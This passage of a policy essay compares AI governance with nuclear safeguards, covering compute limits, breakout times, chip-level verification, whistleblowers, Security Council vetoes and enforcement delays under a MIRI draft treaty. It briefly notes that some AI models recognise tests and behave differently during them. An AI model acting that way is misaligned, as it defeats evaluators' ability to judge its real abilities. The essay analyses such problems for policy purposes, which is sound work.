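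Counting chips also does not show what they compute. To find out, an agency would have to compare the work a data centre declares with the total computation its chips performed. Suppose a centre runs 100,000 H100s at half speed all year, and inspectors can measure the total to within 1 per cent. The possible error is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for 15 training runs at the draft's limit. As with plutonium, more frequent accounting would help inspectors catch a sudden diversion, but they could still miss one spread over months.

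The agency could instead try to measure what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the comparison with the IAEA fails here. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but a test can show only that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently during them. A limit on operations is a poor measure of danger, but inspectors have a better chance of enforcing it.

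### How quickly a country could cross the limit

Iran's safeguards agreement let it enrich uranium to 60 per cent. An AI agreement that restricted only the use of chips would leave the same gap. A country or company could own a huge data centre, run permitted models on it for years, and then switch it to a forbidden training run.

The table shows how long such a run would take on H100s working at half their theoretical speed. It assumes the chips work together well and the developer has its data and software ready.

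| Chips | 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's limit) | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

Crossing the lower limit would not by itself create a dangerous system. Companies had trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025, and MIRI set it low to allow for better algorithms. But those models give a country a head start towards a dangerous one, as a stock of enriched uranium does towards a bomb. The draft would forbid retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ operations, which a centre with 100,000 chips could perform in about half an hour.

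The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by limiting its centrifuges and uranium. A similar cap on chips could be calculated from the same figures. To keep a country at least a year away from 10²⁶ operations, the cap would have to be about 6,400 H100s, or 64 if the threshold were 10²⁴.

Countries would give up much more under such a cap than Iran did under its own. Iran's only nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel, so Iran could give up most of its centrifuges without losing electricity. The chips that train AI models also run them for hospitals, businesses and armies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may make breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They nonetheless propose keeping the chips, under monitoring, so that people can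 go on using existing AI systems.

That choice makes the plan depend on a fast response. Inspectors in the building might notice a forbidden run within minutes, but they could not stop it if the government had decided to go ahead.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. They must check that a developer has described its declared computing truthfully, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it. For this they propose six largely independent layers of verification:

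- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signals such as power use, combined with repeating part of the declared work on a trusted computer;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If one layer failed, the others could still reveal a breach. But Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the first three layers until researchers solve several open problems. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation.

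Ansari similarly concluded that the hardware methods an international treaty needs most, such as counters built into chips and off-switches, are among the least developed. Ansari estimates that developing them and putting them into enough chips would take six to eight years or more. The paper suggests that chip manufacturing could spread to more countries between 2032 and 2036, which would make these features harder to require. Work begun in 2026 might therefore finish just in time or too late. These are one researcher's ratings of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead.

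The hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could check the chips for damage, as they check IAEA seals. Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture a more serious risk than tampering, because it could affect a whole production run. The United States and China both design AI chips, so each would want to examine the other's.

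The nuclear record also supports relying on informants. Few of the serious breaches first came to light through the IAEA's own work, and an informant ended Taiwan's second attempt to separate plutonium. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect an informant from his own government. MIRI's draft would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This might encourage an engineer to report a secret training run, though it would help less if the run involved only a few loyal people.

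Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than for nuclear inspection. An inspector with enough access to a data centre could copy a valuable model, whereas counting centrifuges does not let an inspector take uranium. For any training run above 10²² operations, MIRI's draft would require the developer to show inspectors all its code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on small computers that both sides have vetted and physically secured, so that inspectors learn whether a rule was broken without seeing the model. This is a good solution in principle, but most of the necessary equipment has not been built.

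Governments would also worry that inspections could help an enemy attack them. Iran says its enemies could use inspection data to choose targets, and MIRI's draft would give other countries more reason to say the same. The draft would require members to register the location of every large group of chips, give all of this information to the United States and China, and permit members to destroy AI hardware as a last resort. A rival with satellites could find most large data centres anyway, so the register might add little. Details about the chips, the connections between them and the work they do would be more useful to an attacker, and inspectors could keep those out of general reports.

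### When the suspects have vetoes

Iraq, North Korea and Iran had no veto in the Security Council and were much weaker than the governments trying to stop them. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can each veto any Council measure against themselves. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes that AI rules need safeguards to stop powerful governments from shielding themselves.

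MIRI's draft would give the United States and China more protection than they have at the IAEA, whose Board can outvote either of them. An executive council, at first consisting only of those two countries, would have to agree on every inspection of a suspected site and on any finding of a breach. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against one of its companies.

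The best defence of this arrangement is that neither country would join without it. Each would also still monitor the other through its own intelligence services, and could respond without a joint finding. Cold War arms treaties worked in much this way. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each checked the other's compliance without a vote by an international board.

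The IAEA is therefore a better model for dealing with third countries than for a dispute between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. Even with third countries, the two would first have to agree on what they want. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

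AI rules are easier to enforce than nuclear ones in one respect. Private companies do much of the most advanced work, and a government can stop a company on its own territory with courts and police. If the government wants to enforce the rules, it does not need the Security Council. If the government itself is behind the breach, or wants its companies to win, the nuclear record gives little reason to expect enforcement to work.

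### What a delay of 42 months would mean

Iran's case took 42 months to go from public disclosure to the Security Council, and AI systems can change a great deal in that time. One common measure of their progress is the task horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both estimate that it doubles about every four months.

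At that rate, 42 months would cover about ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase. If AI systems could handle one-hour tasks when the breach came to light, their successors could handle 1,000-hour tasks, about half a working year, by the time the case reached the Council. This calculation illustrates how slow the procedure is. It is not a forecast, since the doubling may slow down, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous.

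Even the IAEA's faster cases look slow by this measure. The Board took ten months to report North Korea after first hearing of the problem in June 1992. Ten months would cover two and a half doublings, or almost a sixfold increase.

MIRI's draft sets much shorter deadlines. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council called for an inspection, the country would then have 24 hours to open the site. In an urgent case, the head of the technical staff could change the limits on training immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the council's approval.

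These deadlines would speed up the fact-finding, but in Iran's case governments spent 27 of the 42 months deciding what to do. The draft sets no deadline for its executive council to agree, so the longest delay could remain.

### Changes that the nuclear record suggests

Governments could agree on penalties before anyone breaks the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a graduated response in which serious or repeated violations go to a multilateral body and can lead to export controls and loss of access to shared computing facilities. The United States and China might accept such a system for other countries. If it also applied to them, they would have to give up the freedom to judge each case, which the Security Council's permanent members declined to do when Goldschmidt proposed fixed penalties for nuclear breaches. Iraq's experience suggests agreeing on the rewards for compliance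 in advance too, since its leaders stopped cooperating when they no longer believed that sanctions would end.

A reversed veto would let one country stop an activity even if others wanted to protect it. Snapback worked this way by letting one country restore UN sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions and blocked the panel that would have monitored them. A reversed veto therefore works best when enforcing the decision doesn't require help from the countries that object.

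An AI agreement might let inspectors veto a training run before it starts. MIRI's draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any run above 10²² operations. Belfield and others have suggested building this rule into hardware, so that a large run could not start without a cryptographic signature from every party. Ansari calls the hardware idea speculative and knows of no prototype. The United States and China would also each have to let the other delay its most valuable industry, perhaps for commercial reasons. Making approval automatic unless an inspector identifies a specific breach would reduce that risk, but it would also weaken the veto.

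Restricting the chip supply is the closest thing to a penalty that governments can already impose without a Security Council vote. The United States would need its allies in the supply chain to cooperate, and China would have to restrict its own chip exports similarly. But an embargo does not remove chips a country already has, just as import bans could not stop North Korea's home-built reactor. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict controls backfire by pushing the target country to develop its own chip industry.

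Chips that other countries could switch off remotely would make the penalty much stronger. The IAEA has never had that power over reactors. Most importing countries would be reluctant to let a foreign government shut down their computers, so the chip-producing countries would probably have to share control, for example by requiring a majority of member governments to approve a shutdown.

Permanent on-site monitoring would be the best way to shorten the delay in detection. Inspectors in Iran under the 2015 deal, and at Yongbyon during North Korea's freeze, could report a change quickly, but both governments later removed much of the monitoring. For AI, the United States and China would each have to admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres. The two countries would also have to agree on how to respond if inspectors were expelled, because 100,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit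 on the day of the expulsion.

Obligations that continue after a country withdraws would address the problem raised by North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A duty to return foreign equipment would be harder to apply to AI, since a departing country could keep copies of its models and might hide its chips. The licensed chips that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would work better, because the agency could stop renewing the licences. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip's performance falls to 1 per cent of normal when its licence expires.

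With a licensing system built into AI chips, a country that withdrew would immediately lose computing power, without anyone having to enter the country. But a country that makes its own chips could build new ones without the restriction. The United States and China, which have the most to lose from such a rule and are best able to escape it, would therefore have to put the licensing system into their own chips and accept that they too would lose computing power if they withdrew.

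All of these changes would be easier to use against a smaller country than against either of the two leading countries. They would still be useful if the leading countries had agreed to stop and wanted to prevent anyone else from overtaking them, but they would do little to bring about that agreement.

### What verification can do without force

Rivals may be able to stop dangerous AI development without an agency that can compel them. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer that both stop, but each would rather continue than be the only one to stop. Without inspections, both continue because neither can trust the other. If inspections let each see that the other has stopped, each can stop without risking being the only one. Baker and colleagues make this argument for verification, saying that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are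 doing the same.

If one side cheats on such an agreement, the penalty is that the other side resumes development, which requires no vote or troops. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections of each other's nuclear plants on a similar basis, although neither could have forced the other to comply.

Verification could also make narrower agreements possible. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to many countries partly because it cannot see how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could confirm how the chips are used, American companies might sell more of them while the government still prevented the uses it fears.

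If governments are prepared to sabotage each other's AI projects, credible inspections could also prevent attacks based on false suspicions. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of such sabotage deters any country from trying to dominate the others with superintelligent AI. But inspections may not prevent an attack even when the inspectors are right, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

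The argument works only if both governments prefer a joint halt. In September 2026 the United States rejected any new global body to constrain AI, and better inspections would not by themselves change that preference. The argument also requires both sides to interpret a refusal to admit inspectors sensibly. Baker and colleagues say that governments could presume a country guilty if it blocks inspectors. That rule would deter obstruction, but a country might also refuse because it fears espionage or attack.

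Most of all, inspectors would have to discover cheating while the other side could still catch up. Resuming work would be an adequate response to a secret training run that put a rival a few weeks ahead, but it would come too late if the run produced a system that nobody could control or that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Verification without force is therefore most useful for limits set well below the dangerous level, and nobody yet knows where that level is.
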